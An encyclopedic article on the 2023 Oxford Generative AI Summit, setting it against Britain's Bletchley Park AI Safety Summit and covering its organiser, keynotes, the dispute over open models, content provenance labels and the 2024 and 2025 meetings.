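# The Oxford Generative AI Summit of 2023

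## Britain's AI debate before the Bletchley Park summit

The Oxford Generative AI Summit is a conference on generative AI and society that an organisation called OxGen AI first held in autumn 2023. Generative AI produces text, images, audio, video or code in response to a request. Britain was then having an unusually public argument about the technology, because the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had invited governments and AI companies to an AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. The government wanted to discuss the most capable models and the worst harms they might cause. Many researchers, including several at Oxford, thought this was the wrong subject or at least too narrow.

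### From ChatGPT to "frontier AI"

Most people first encountered generative AI as a chatbot, a program that answers typed questions in fluent prose. Chatbots run on large language models, which companies build in two phases. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper from October 2023, describes both. In pre-training, the model processes millions or billions of documents, predicting each next word. Its predictions are random at first but improve with each correction, until it can predict the next word in a document far better than a person can. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on carefully chosen data so that it handles particular tasks or behaves as they and their users want. Pre-training takes nearly all the computing power. The best models of 2023 cost tens of millions of pounds to develop, so a few rich companies made them and many smaller firms built products on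 top of them.

These models could hold a long conversation, write working code, summarise documents and score highly in school exams. They also gave false answers in a confident tone, and often got stuck in loops when programmers set them long tasks to do on their own.

The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, so ChatGPT's first anniversary fell in the same month as the Bletchley summit, as ITPro's *November rundown* (2023) noted. By then the chatbot had passed 150 million users, according to *Sir Nigel Shadbolt at the AI Fringe* (2023) from the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British organisation that works on access to data. The same piece reported that the Labour MP Harriet Harman had drawn a comparison with the Online Safety Act, a law on harmful internet content that took Parliament ten years to produce. At that pace, the technology would change several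 times before a government finished drafting a law.

The models' rapid improvement contributed to the debate, as did their popularity. GPT-4 appeared within months of GPT-3.5 and scored around the human median on calculus questions, where GPT-3.5 had scored below most people. Developers could forecast that a bigger model would predict words better, but they could not reliably forecast which new abilities it would have. Some of the people building these systems also sounded alarmed. In May 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, then the three leading developers, and discussed AI with the other G7 leaders at Hiroshima. Soon afterwards hundreds of AI experts signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak announced the summit a week later, on 7 June, the day he met President Biden in Washington. National ambition also played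 a part. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, ranked Britain third in the world in AI and presented its departure from the European Union as a chance to act faster.

The government chose the term "frontier AI" for the summit and defined it as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Its examples were the models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard. Frontier AI overlaps with generative AI but is not the same. The image generator DALL·E 3 is generative AI, but the discussion paper left it out as too narrow because it could not do a wide enough variety of tasks. Isabelle Doran, head of the Association of Photographers, told a London audience that autumn that creative workers were the canaries in the coal mine. Much of her members' problem with generative AI lay outside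 what the government proposed to discuss.

### What happened at Bletchley

In its introduction to the meeting, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government explained why the summit focused on two kinds of risk. One was misuse, such as using a model to help with a biological or cyber attack, and the other was loss of control, where an advanced system stops acting in line with human intentions. The government accepted that AI also brought misinformation, discrimination and the possible large-scale automation of jobs, but held that work on these was already under way in the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7's Hiroshima process and its own white paper on AI regulation. The summit had five objectives, including a shared understanding of frontier risks, a process for international cooperation, and measures that individual companies should take.

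The government intended the Bletchley Park summit to be small. It planned for about 100 participants, and about 150 attended. They came from governments, international organisations, universities, civil society groups and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese firms Alibaba and Tencent. Sunak knew that some people would object to inviting China, but he argued that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power.

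On the first day of the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They undertook to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks and to develop national policies to address them, "recognising our approaches may differ", but none of these commitments is enforceable. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

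On the second day, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), a group of countries and companies agreed that governments should help test the next generation of models before release. The countries present also backed a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do testing and research inside government. Participants left the harder proposals for later summits, including turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law and presuming a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe.

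The institute is still operating in 2026, now as the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, chose the new name in February 2025 because, as Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee, it better reflected a focus on risks with security implications. Further summits have been held in Seoul, Paris and India, and Geneva is due to host the next on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

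### The dispute over the agenda

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered at the Royal Society in London on 26 October, Sunak (2023) described losing control of AI as an extreme and improbable case. He told people not to lose sleep over it and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued that the government had to prepare anyway, because the consequences would be so serious and so many of the developers themselves had warned of them. He also said that only the companies were testing their models, even though they were racing one another and did not fully understand what they had built. He gave this as a reason for the institute, since a state, unlike a company, could assess dangers to national security.

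Bengio described the technical risks a week before the summit, at a panel held by the London think tank Chatham House. He said that existing systems could already help someone design toxic chemicals, and that models able to program as well as the best humans would endanger computer security. The underlying problem, he said, was that nobody knew how to build an AI system that reliably behaves as its makers intend, and competition was making safety a lower priority.

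Sunak had said that Britain would not "rush to regulate" because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, replied the same day, in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), that researchers had spent years explaining how AI works and mapping its social harms. Europe had written its 1995 data protection rules, which covered automated processing, long before anything like ChatGPT existed; legislators had started from the values they wanted to protect and let the technology adapt. He welcomed the attention to near-term risks in the papers that the government released with the speech. After the summit he was more critical, saying in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023) that its focus on frontier AI meant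 a decade of research on existing systems was "effectively being ignored". He also warned against using frontier AI as an excuse to leave known harms unregulated.

Lulu Shi, a lecturer in Oxford's education department, argued that talk of human extinction drew attention away from surveillance and other uses of AI that were already punishing marginalised people. In her view, social justice had never been central to the discussion. Matthias Holweg of Oxford's business school doubted the catastrophic scenarios themselves. He said AI was still several key stages of development away from running out of control, and he saw no credible path to its ever becoming sentient. For him, the present danger was that AI systems decide who gets access to services such as finance and education, and may shut some people out. The philosopher Carissa Véliz objected to Sunak's association with technology executives,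 arguing that they had a financial interest in the outcome and should not dominate a conversation about how to regulate them.

The summit's own papers partly support this. The Declaration mentions bias, privacy and fairness, and John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, made the opposite criticism, that its signatories had stretched "safety" to cover nearly every value. Participants also told the chair that current harms deserved the same energy and urgency as those at the frontier. But the governments acknowledged current harms and mostly left them for others to address. The work they started, pre-release testing and Bengio's report, was on frontier models. The new institute's formal remit was wider and included bias and misinformation, but its work also began with advanced models.

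It is harder to say whether the referral did any damage. The government's position would work if the other forums acted, but Sunak's reluctance to legislate gave critics a reason to think that, in Britain at least, they would not. The dispute was therefore at least as much about regulation as about catastrophe, and people could agree about one while disagreeing about the other. Bengio, who took the extreme risks as seriously as anyone, wanted governments to register and license the largest models immediately, which was much more than Sunak was offering. Francine Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body concerned with AI's effects on society, sat on the same Chatham House panel. She called the summit's focus too narrow but thought that she and Bengio would probably ask for many of the same things.

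Of the Oxford academics who gave the summit credit, Robert Trager, director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, was the most specific. He pointed to the new safety institutes in Britain and the United States, to China's presence, and to Bengio's report, which he hoped could do for AI what the UN's climate panel does for climate science. He also valued the recognition that governments need to monitor models during development, not only at release, but he saw no agreed route to international standards. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought that the only alternative had been no summit at all. Their colleague Keegan McBride said the summit had failed on its own terms, because Britain had tried to set the rules but the G7 and an American executive order on AI, issued two days before the meeting opened, had undercut it.

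Helen Margetts, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, was one of the few academics at the summit. Margetts (2023) wrote in *Professor Helen Margetts shares her insights on the AI Safety Summit* that the narrow agenda had lowered her expectations, but the day "did feel important", partly because American and Chinese representatives spoke from the same stage. She considered the agreement on testing definite progress, regardless of one's views on existential risk.

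### The other meetings of those weeks

Margetts wrote, with some weariness, of a prologue, an official fringe, a "fringe of the fringe" and a post-fringe. The government itself held four official preparatory events, with the Alan Turing Institute on 11 October, the British Academy on 12 October, the trade association techUK on 17 October and the Royal Society on 25 October. In a later summary of its consultations, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), it gave a total of 24 events and named two more partners, the Founders Forum and the British Standards Institution.

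The Oxford Internet Institute held a debate at Keble College, Oxford, on Britain's role in developing and regulating AI. The institute published its account, *OII hosts debate on UK's role in regulation and development of AI* (2023), on 28 October but did not say when the debate took place. McBride chaired the panel, and Margetts spoke alongside Sue Daley of techUK, Karen Croxson of the Competition and Markets Authority and Kayla Blomquist, a researcher at the institute. Margetts worried that talk of existential risk would frighten people needlessly, though she wanted research into long-term dangers to continue. Croxson listed more immediate dangers, such as fake reviews, fraud and a few firms' growing hold on the market. The panel also heard an estimate, reported in the University of Oxford's *Risks, regulation*, that some 70 British authorities shared responsibility for regulating AI, many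 of which did not regard it as their job. This was awkward for the government, which was relying on existing bodies to handle everyday harms.

On 26 October, a few hours after Sunak's speech, the university's public policy school held an online panel with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The school advertised it as a discussion of whether countries could cooperate meaningfully on governing AI (Blavatnik School of Government, 2023). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, moderated. The speakers were Martin, Trager, Roxana Radu of the Blavatnik School and Julie Owono, a member of the board that reviews Meta's content decisions.

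The AI Fringe was the largest gathering outside the government's programme. It ran from 30 October to 3 November, mainly at the British Library in London. Its organisers wanted a place for people who were not invited to Bletchley, and they ran it "completely independently" of the summit (Smith, 2023, *AI Fringe*). Each day had its own theme, from what AI safety means in practice to work, law and democracy. The campaign group Connected by Data brought 11 members of the public to watch and discuss the talks, and they drew up seven recommendations at the end of the week. The group had also helped the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group organise an open letter calling for communities and workers to have a voice at the summit. According to the group's *Data Policy Digest* (2023), the letter drew more than 100 signatories.

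The Oxford summit took place shortly before the AI Fringe and Bletchley, and the ODI listed the three in that order when it looked back on the autumn's British events. Neither the Oxford summit nor OxGen AI is among the partners the government named, although the government did not list all 24 of its events. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) list of confirmed attendees includes the University of Oxford, the Oxford Internet Institute and the Blavatnik School, but not OxGen AI. No published source shows a formal link between the Oxford and Bletchley summits.

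## The October 2023 meeting: organisers, speakers and arguments

The first Oxford Generative AI Summit took place in October 2023, probably in the second half of the month. Cassidy Bereskin, a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute, led the organising, and the heads of two Oxford colleges gave keynotes. The published accounts contain almost nothing about the rest of the programme, the audience or the finances.

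### Date, place and host

Nobody who wrote about the meeting at the time gave its exact dates, but two sources narrow them down. In *Highlighting our work on Generative AI*, a round-up of the Oxford Internet Institute's research and events, Malbas (2023) wrote on 27 October that the summit "took place in October 2023", so it was over, or nearly over, by then. Truepic, a Californian company that makes tools for verifying images, invited readers to register for the summit in its newsletter *Combining Multiple Techniques for Greater Transparency in Content*. The newsletter is undated, but it covers fake videos about the war between Israel and Hamas, which began on 7 October, and the file name of one of its screenshots is from 13 October. If Truepic sent it out around then, the meeting fell between roughly 13 and 27 October. That fits the order in which the ODI (2023) listed the autumn's events,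 with Oxford before the AI Fringe.

Truepic gave the location only as Oxford University. The most likely college is Jesus, where the summit met a year later, according to ITIF's *Oxford Generative AI Summit 2024* (2024), an event notice from a Washington think tank. The college's principal gave one of the 2023 keynotes, and its new Digital Hub already hosted regular events on AI. The hub was due to hold a symposium on creative uses of AI and robotics in May 2023, and University of Oxford's *Is the existential threat of AI overhyped* (2023) advertised a panel there on 21 November. This does not prove that the summit was at Jesus. Jesus College's *Digital Hub News* has no item on it, which counts slightly against the hub because the college was already announcing a video games conference for the following March, but the list stops in September 2023, a month before the summit.

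The host is also less certain for 2023 than for later years. Malbas and Truepic connected the meeting with Bereskin but mentioned no organisation. ITIF named OxGen AI as the host in 2024, and a press release from OxGen AI (2025) calls Bereskin its founder, but the passage that quotes her gives no founding date. She may have set up the organisation for the first summit or given the name to something that had started more informally.

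Truepic billed the summit as a "multi stakeholder event" on the uses, implications and future of generative AI in society. The term usually means a mixture of companies, officials, academics and campaigners. ITIF described the 2024 meeting in nearly the same words, so the purpose seems not to have changed. Malbas, Truepic and the ODI did not report how many people came in 2023, who sponsored the event or what the sessions were. The University of Oxford's *Kate Joynes-Burgess*, an undated alumni profile, lists her as a member of the summit's advisory board, but she may have joined after the first meeting.

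### Bereskin and the problem of trust

According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Cassidy Bereskin*, Bereskin studied political science at McMaster University in Canada, took a master's degree at the institute in 2022 and began her doctorate there that October, only a year before the summit. She researches synthetic visual disinformation, meaning false or misleading images and videos made or altered by computer, and whether telling viewers where such material came from helps to combat it. She also wrote a handbook on disinformation and AI for parliamentarians.

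Students at the institute had been holding similar events all year. Malbas credited them with a leading part in the Oxford Synthetic Media Forum in early 2023. Flickr Foundation's *Oxford Synthetic Media Forum 2023* (2023) described the forum as "Oxford's first conference on generative AI". The foundation, which looks after the photographs on Flickr, had a speaker on the forum's panel about art, media and copyright. Another doctoral student, Felix Simon, held two symposia at Balliol College, one in May on AI in the news and one in June on generative AI, journalism and democracy. Students had therefore already built up some of the audience and expertise for the Oxford summit.

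The closest thing to a statement of why Bereskin wanted such a conference is what she wrote that autumn in Truepic's newsletter, which identifies her as the summit's director. She wrote that AI-generated content was affecting the media, politics and education, and that misleading material could undermine people's ability "to make an informed decision about what to believe". She argued that trustworthy sources and openness about where content came from would help people judge it, and that discussion among the different groups involved could then inform efforts to rebuild "a shared foundation of online trust".

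The same newsletter described two technical ways to show where content came from. Content Credentials, a standard that Adobe, Microsoft and the camera makers Leica and Nikon were adopting, attaches a record of an image's origin to the file. A viewer can open the record to see, for example, whether a camera or an AI model produced the image, but a website may strip out the record when somebody uploads the file. A digital watermark is more likely to survive because it is part of the image itself, a faint pattern that people do not notice but software can detect. Truepic had just combined the two methods on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and described this as a first for a major platform.

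Even labels that survive are of limited use, because honest publishers will attach them but people who want to deceive can use a program that leaves them out. Until nearly all genuine pictures carry credentials, viewers can conclude very little from a picture without them. Labels also don't address some harms. Truepic reported that Spanish police had identified more than 30 victims, aged 12 to 14, of an app that produced fake nude images. The girls would have suffered even if everyone involved had known the images were fake.

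Researchers also disagreed about how much deception there was to prevent. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, told Truepic that by 18 September it had found 467 sites publishing articles written largely or entirely by AI with little human oversight. The count does not measure how many people read or believed the articles. As Malbas noted, Simon published an article that October suggesting that fears about generative AI's effect on misinformation were overblown. Bereskin's concern does not depend on the worst forecasts, since people may want to know where a picture came from even if few fakes fool them. But the scale of the problem affects how much a society should spend on labelling, and in October 2023 that was still an open question at her own institute.

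### The keynotes by Shadbolt and Tarassenko

Two speakers can be confirmed, Sir Nigel Shadbolt and Lionel Tarassenko, but the evidence for both is poor. A listing on clip.africa.com, *keynote address from sir nigel shadbolt*, gives the Oxford Generative AI Summit 2023 as the occasion and a length of 30 minutes and 31 seconds. *Generative Ai Summit 2023 Stage 1*, on baks.verde.ag, includes an almost identical title for a keynote by Tarassenko. Both websites copy video titles from elsewhere, and neither has a transcript or leads to the original recording. The matching titles suggest that they came from the same video channel, and there is no obvious reason to doubt that the two men spoke. Neither listing records what they argued. Both men spoke publicly about AI elsewhere within a few weeks of the summit, and those remarks show what they were thinking about at the time, but they are not a record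 of the keynotes.

Sir Nigel Shadbolt is a computer scientist, the principal of Jesus College and a co-founder of the ODI. He also led the development of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's undated interview *Professor Sir Nigel Shadbolt FREng FRS*. In the interview, he called generative AI "the latest variant" of a field that goes back to Alan Turing. At the AI Fringe, he said that developers need to know where to find reliable data, and that they risk "model collapse" if they train AI systems on the output of other AI systems.

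Model collapse happens because samples tend to miss rare things. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions an obscure fact. A developer who picks a thousand documents at random has about a 37% chance of missing it (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). A model trained on a sample without the fact is unlikely to write about it, so if the next model learns only from the first one's output, the fact is probably lost for good. Over several generations, the unusual parts of human writing disappear, while common phrases and earlier models' mistakes make up more and more of the text.

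This depends on AI text replacing human text. A developer who keeps the old human documents also keeps the obscure facts, and one who can pick out accurate AI output may even gain by adding it. Models have improved a great deal since 2023 even though the web has filled with AI writing, so nothing like a general collapse has happened. But developers can take these precautions only if they can tell human documents from AI ones. As a remedy, Shadbolt proposed an open data infrastructure, which could supply models with reliable material and help counter misinformation. At the ODI's own summit on 7 November, he said people need to know where data comes from and whether a human or an algorithm produced it. Bereskin wanted people looking at pictures to have much the same information.

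On that occasion Shadbolt was in conversation with Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web and co-founded the ODI with him. Berners-Lee complained that AI worked for big companies and wanted it to work for the individual user, as a doctor or lawyer does. Shadbolt was interested in the idea of AI that is loyal to people, and repeated the late computer scientist Patrick Winston's line that AIs are "smart but not smart like us". He also wanted people to have the right to appeal to a human against decisions that machines make about them.

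Tarassenko, a professor of electrical engineering and the president of Reuben College, criticised the government's agenda more directly. On 26 October, in the University of Oxford's collection of responses to Sunak's speech, he argued that extrapolating beyond the data often gives results "no better than random". He therefore doubted that anyone could learn much by thinking about long-term risks without supporting data.

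If two quantities start at 100, and one grows by 10 a year while the other grows by 10% a year, they reach 130 and about 133 after three years, too close to tell apart if the measurements are slightly off. After thirty years they reach 400 and about 1,745. The early data fit both rules, so the forecast depends almost entirely on which rule the forecaster assumed.

If nobody can extrapolate reliably, that is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about AI, including predictions that it will be safe. It is a weaker reason to ignore long-term risks, because Sunak's case for preparing had rested on the size of the danger, not its likelihood. There is also no data to study before an unprecedented disaster. Tarassenko did not rule out work on such dangers, but he wanted it to build on evidence about present ones.

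He wanted to use evidence from driverless taxis in San Francisco, which occasionally behaved dangerously, because he considered giving AI systems some autonomy one of the technology's main risks. He proposed that researchers independent of the taxi companies study all the data, under an international body modelled on the UN's climate panel, and said governments might have to regulate if the companies refused to share it. What the researchers learned about containing these failures might then apply to later and larger ones. That is uncertain, because a general-purpose model can fail in many more ways than a taxi, and less visibly. But independent access to companies' safety data would be useful even if the lessons did not carry over, including to people who disagree with him about the long term.

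Reuben College (2023) reported that Tarassenko, who criticised the Bletchley summit, had reviewed the government's briefing papers for it. He had also chaired a meeting in Oxford on the risks of frontier AI, where engineers and computer scientists met scholars from the social sciences and humanities. This meeting was probably separate from the Oxford summit, because the college did not call it by that name and described a discussion among academics on a narrower subject.

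His keynote may have had little to do with any of this. He often explains to general audiences how the technology works, and had given a half-hour talk at Reuben College on the inner workings of models like ChatGPT. In *Generative AI*, a talk at the London headquarters of the accountancy firm EY, Tarassenko (2026) again started with the history, describing the neural networks of the late 1980s and 1990s, which had only hundreds of weights (the adjustable numbers a model learns). He then went on to language models and the falsehoods they produce.

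### McBride, Miller and the argument over open models

The sharpest exchange reported from Oxford that month may not have taken place at the summit. Hunt (2023), in *Musk on way but key questions remain ahead of Sunak's AI summit*, an Evening Standard article of 31 October, described a row at "a tech conference in Oxford a few days ago". Keegan McBride, then a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, wanted AI models to be "democratised" so that companies such as Google could never dominate the industry. Carl Miller, research director at the think tank Demos, warned of what the models could do in the wrong hands, called opening AI to the masses a hippy fantasy and said that the police were already struggling with cybercrime. McBride replied by asking who cared what Britain thought, since all the real innovation was in San Francisco.

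Hunt did not name the conference in his account of the row. It may have been the Oxford summit, but that is only a guess, since there is no evidence that McBride or Miller was there and Oxford had plenty of other AI events that month. Another candidate is the debate at Keble College on Britain's role in AI, which McBride chaired. Malbas dated what appears to be the same event to 26 October, five days before the article. The summit fits the date about as well, and "tech conference" describes it better than it describes a single panel. Miller was also not among the speakers the Oxford Internet Institute named for the debate.

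Wherever it took place, the row was about open models, which anyone can download, run and alter. The subject came up again at Bletchley and the AI Fringe, according to a Politico newsletter of 3 November reproduced by OpenUK (2023), an organisation promoting open technology. Politico put OpenAI and Anthropic, which kept their models closed, in one camp, along with people worried about existential risk. In the other camp were Meta, Stability AI and the research group EleutherAI, which were developing open models. The companies on both sides had commercial reasons for their views. Politico summed up the dispute as whether open models were dangerous or only threatened the profits of big technology firms.

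McBride was right that openness limits a company's power over its customers. A firm that sells access to a closed model can raise the price, change the model or cut people off. Once it publishes a model's parameters, it can't do any of these things to people who already have a copy, and competitors can build on the work. Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning, gave a reason to want such limits when he told the University of Oxford that a few "opaque tech firms" were in effect governing the technology.

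Openness does less to change who can build the models. Few could afford to train one, so the public got a powerful open model only when a rich organisation chose to release one, and that organisation could keep its next model private. Running a large model for many users also takes expensive computers, which a few companies own. Open models make a stranglehold harder, but they cannot rule one out as McBride hoped they would.

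McBride's support for open models was also in tension with an article he had written for the website Just Security. According to Malbas's summary, McBride argued there that the West must concentrate on winning a battle for AI supremacy. The West's rivals can download open models too. The two positions are compatible if open development speeds up Western companies more than it helps everyone else, but that claim needs evidence.

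Miller's main argument was that developers lose control of an open model once they release it. The operator of a closed model can refuse a request, close a criminal's account and hand records to the police. Nobody can do that with a copy running on a criminal's own computer, and the criminal can retrain it to remove the safeguards. The developer also can't recall the model if it turns out to be more dangerous than expected. This makes the shortage of police more serious, because detectives have to deal with some crimes that the operator of a closed model could have stopped.

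However, criminals can also misuse closed models, and they had email, forged documents and image editors before any of these models existed. The risk from an open model depends on how much it adds to what they could already do. It may add very little for a fraudster who wants fluent English, but it could add a great deal for someone looking for unknown weaknesses in a bank's software. Open models also help the people defending the bank, who can run them on private systems without sending confidential code to another company. Miller's objection is therefore strongest for the most capable models, where a mistaken release would do the most harm, while McBride's argument is strongest for models whose abilities are already widely available.

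Both arguments also depend on how far open models lag behind closed ones. If the lag is a few months, keeping a model closed gives software companies a little time to fix weaknesses, but criminals will soon get the same abilities from an open model. If the lag is several years, keeping the model closed achieves much more, and McBride has more reason to fear a stranglehold.

McBride's closing remark about Britain had some support in Oxford. Matthias Holweg of the business school told the University of Oxford that companies would follow one global standard, which he expected American legislators, the European Union and the big technology firms to settle between them. He thought Britain's decisions were irrelevant to most of the companies concerned. That is a fair argument about who writes the rules for developers, but it does not address Miller's point about policing. If somebody in Britain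 loses their savings to a fraud, the British police have to deal with it wherever the model came from.

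## Published results and the later Oxford summits

Recordings exist of at least two keynotes from the 2023 meeting, but no report, joint statement or list of recommendations from it has been found, nor has any official document that cites it. The summit met again at Jesus College in October 2024 and October 2025. An events website listed a fourth meeting for October 2026, but no account of it has been found.

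### What remained of the 2023 meeting

The recordings are of Shadbolt and Tarassenko. The video of Shadbolt's talk, *keynote address from sir nigel shadbolt*, was listed with 150 plays about a year after it was posted. The organisers may have filmed other sessions, but no full set of recordings has surfaced.

Bereskin was also finishing a short guide for legislators that autumn, the *Parliamentary Handbook on Disinformation, AI and Synthetic Media* (2023). It is the nearest thing to a written result of the summit, but it is not a summit publication. The Commonwealth Parliamentary Association produced it with the Organization of American States, where Bereskin was a technical consultant. Her chapters on synthetic media and how to counter it draw on published research and news reports, not on the Oxford talks. Her biographical note mentions the summit and calls OxGen AI "a company". She discusses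 President Biden's executive order of 30 October in the handbook, which has a 2023 copyright date, so she had probably set up the company by the end of that year, within weeks of the first meeting if not before it.

In the handbook, the summit's director distinguishes for legislators between how realistic a fake looks and how believable it is. In March 2022 a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender. People widely recognised it as fake because his head was slightly too large for his body and the message contradicted his public stance. An audio clip of Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, apparently berating his staff was more plausible. It appeared on the first day of his party's conference in October 2023 and quickly drew 1.5 million hits, although nobody knows how many listeners believed it.

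Bereskin also worried that people would stop believing real recordings. Two defendants on trial over the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol tried to argue that AI might have generated a video of them there. Genuine evidence becomes easier to dismiss as people learn about more fakes, an advantage that the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend". Origin records such as Content Credentials help more with this problem than with fakes, because someone with a genuine recording wants to prove where it came from.

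She raised the idea of a national law requiring credentials in digital news. She did not want the labels to judge whether a story was true, and compared them to nutrition labels. Recent laws against false news gave reason for her caution. Human rights organisations had accused Tunisia's president of using one against his critics, and Cambodia's allowed the government to block media it considered a threat to national security. Even a neutral label could do some harm if the law required it, because audiences who expect credentials can more easily dismiss a witness whose phone does not attach them, or who removed the record to stay anonymous.

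The handbook went out to legislators at the start of a year in which more than half the world's population had a chance to vote, according to the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association's *CPA prepares Parliaments for a new era of disinformation* (2024). Bereskin's proposals could therefore reach parliaments through the handbook, but there is no sign that the summit's discussions had a way to reach them.

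The UK government had agreements to report after the Bletchley summit because the participants included ministers and officials who could commit their own governments, although nobody could enforce the Declaration. A Google researcher speaking on a panel in Oxford usually cannot commit the company to anything, and an organiser who invites people to disagree in public has little reason to make them sign a text afterwards.

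Some small meetings that autumn did publish results. The British Academy (2023) released a note of the main themes from its private roundtable with the government on AI for the public good. The conclusions were meant to feed directly into the planning for Bletchley. The public panel that Connected by Data took to the AI Fringe had no such official role, but it agreed on recommendations because its members spent the week working towards them. The Oxford organisers could have published a note of the arguments without asking anyone to agree, which would have made it possible to say what the 2023 meeting was about.

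A conference may also have unrecorded effects, since an official who changes her mind during an informal conversation will not cite it in a policy paper. Without citations there is no evidence that the summit had any influence, but their absence is only weak evidence against it.

### The 2024 meeting

ITIF dated the second summit to 17 October 2024, when Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation spoke about balancing bold innovation with responsible practice. Larry Magid, an American technology journalist who runs the internet safety organisation ConnectSafely, also spoke that year. His article about the 2024 meeting, *Oxford University Panel Discusses AI Regulation* (Magid, 2025), is the fullest account of any Oxford summit. He posted it on 4 February 2025.

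He sat on a panel about regulation with Rafaela Nicolazzi of OpenAI, Joslyn Barnhart, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies the risks of advanced AI. The moderator was Keegan McBride, whose support for open models had featured in the Oxford row the previous autumn.

According to Magid, the panel and the other speakers agreed almost unanimously that regulation was inevitable and necessary. Their agreement carries some weight because two of the panellists worked for companies that any such rules would cover. But "regulation" could mean a licence for the largest models, which Bengio had called for in 2023, or a duty to tell customers they are talking to a machine. Magid did not report what the panellists thought of any particular law.

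He described his own version as the one most people accepted. He wanted rules that dealt with real harms, left room for the technology to change and did not hold back its benefits, and he wanted governments to give general guidelines rather than micromanage. A company could accept all of this and still oppose almost any bill. The emphasis on real harms also leaves out much of what had worried the governments at Bletchley, because the worst dangers they discussed had not happened yet.

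A couple of speakers were more worried about having too many sets of rules. Countries and American states were passing or considering their own laws, some of which conflicted. Linda Lurie, who had worked on science and technology policy in the Biden White House and was then at the consultancy WestExec Advisors, told Magid that companies would have to follow the strictest rules wherever they operated. She called this "kind of unfair and undemocratic", presumably because people in one country would live under rules written by another country's legislators.

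Her prediction holds for only some conflicts. If one country requires a company to keep certain records for at least two years and another requires five, the company can satisfy both by keeping them for five years everywhere. If the second country requires the company to delete them after one year, no single policy satisfies both, and the company has to run two systems or leave one of the markets. Companies can also sell a restricted version of a product in the strict country only. A looser common standard could also be called undemocratic, since it would take away protection that voters in the strict country may have wanted.

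Lurie proposed starting with the laws each country already has, then finding the gaps and filling them in a coordinated way, with companies and civil society taking part. This would avoid a good deal of duplication, since fraud, for example, is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses a chatbot. But somebody would have to enforce the existing laws when AI is involved, and the panel at Keble College had heard a year earlier that many British regulators did not think AI was their job.

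Magid also heard several people say that large companies, mostly American, might dominate generative AI and shut out other countries, especially in Africa and Latin America. These regions could miss the economic gains and get worse products. Models are trained largely on internet text, much of which comes from rich countries and the dominant groups within them, so their output may cover everyone else less well or repeat prejudices about them. A British politician, whom Magid did not name, thought generative AI could help make opportunities more equal for young people as well as adults. When he asked her whether big companies would take it over as they had search and social media, she said she hoped regulation would prevent that. He hoped so too but was "not convinced".

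This worry is related to the one about conflicting rules. Google can afford lawyers in fifty countries, but a start-up in Nairobi probably can't, so conflicting laws may strengthen the companies that people feared. A common standard would help the start-up only if its government had a say in drafting it. Otherwise large firms and rich countries would probably write rules that suited themselves.

Magid described the overall mood as cautious optimism. Speakers brought up job losses, deepfakes, privacy and copyright, but nearly everyone expected large benefits. He was impressed that the people there ranged from Donald Trump's former chief technology officer to sitting Labour MPs. The technology officer was probably Michael Kratsios, who held that post in Trump's first term. The *Oxford Generative AI Summit* listing for the 2026 meeting, on allai.events, includes him and the Labour MP Chi Onwurah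 among past speakers but doesn't give the years they spoke. Nathan Davies, an Oxford doctoral student who moderated some of the panels, told Magid that policymakers, academics and businesspeople were rarely in one place.

### The 2025 meeting

The third summit took place on 16 and 17 October 2025 in the Cheng Kar Shun Digital Hub at Jesus College. In a press release six days before it opened, OxGen AI called it a "landmark" event and forecast more than 200 attendees and more than 50 speakers. The release was written to attract registrations, and The Oxford Magazine (2025) repeated most of its claims in a preview. Talan, a consultancy with a speaker on the programme, put the expected attendance at more than 250 in its notice *Oxford Generative AI Summit*. No count from after the event supports either attendance figure.

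OxGen AI divided the programme into two themes. One was the adoption of generative and "agentic" AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) and how leaders could get value from both. The other was the effect of generative AI on society, including how people work, learn, and make and find information online.

The release listed 13 speakers. Six were from business, including James Manyika of Google, Euan Blair of the training company Multiverse and Prashanth Chandrasekar of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Four were academics, including Shadbolt and Tarassenko, who had both given keynotes in 2023. The others were Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the British government's technology department, Kenneth Cukier of *The Economist* and Nighat Dad of the board that reviews Meta's content decisions. The investor Matt Clifford, also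 among the six from business, had been Sunak's representative for the government's 2023 Bletchley summit, as the ODI noted that year.

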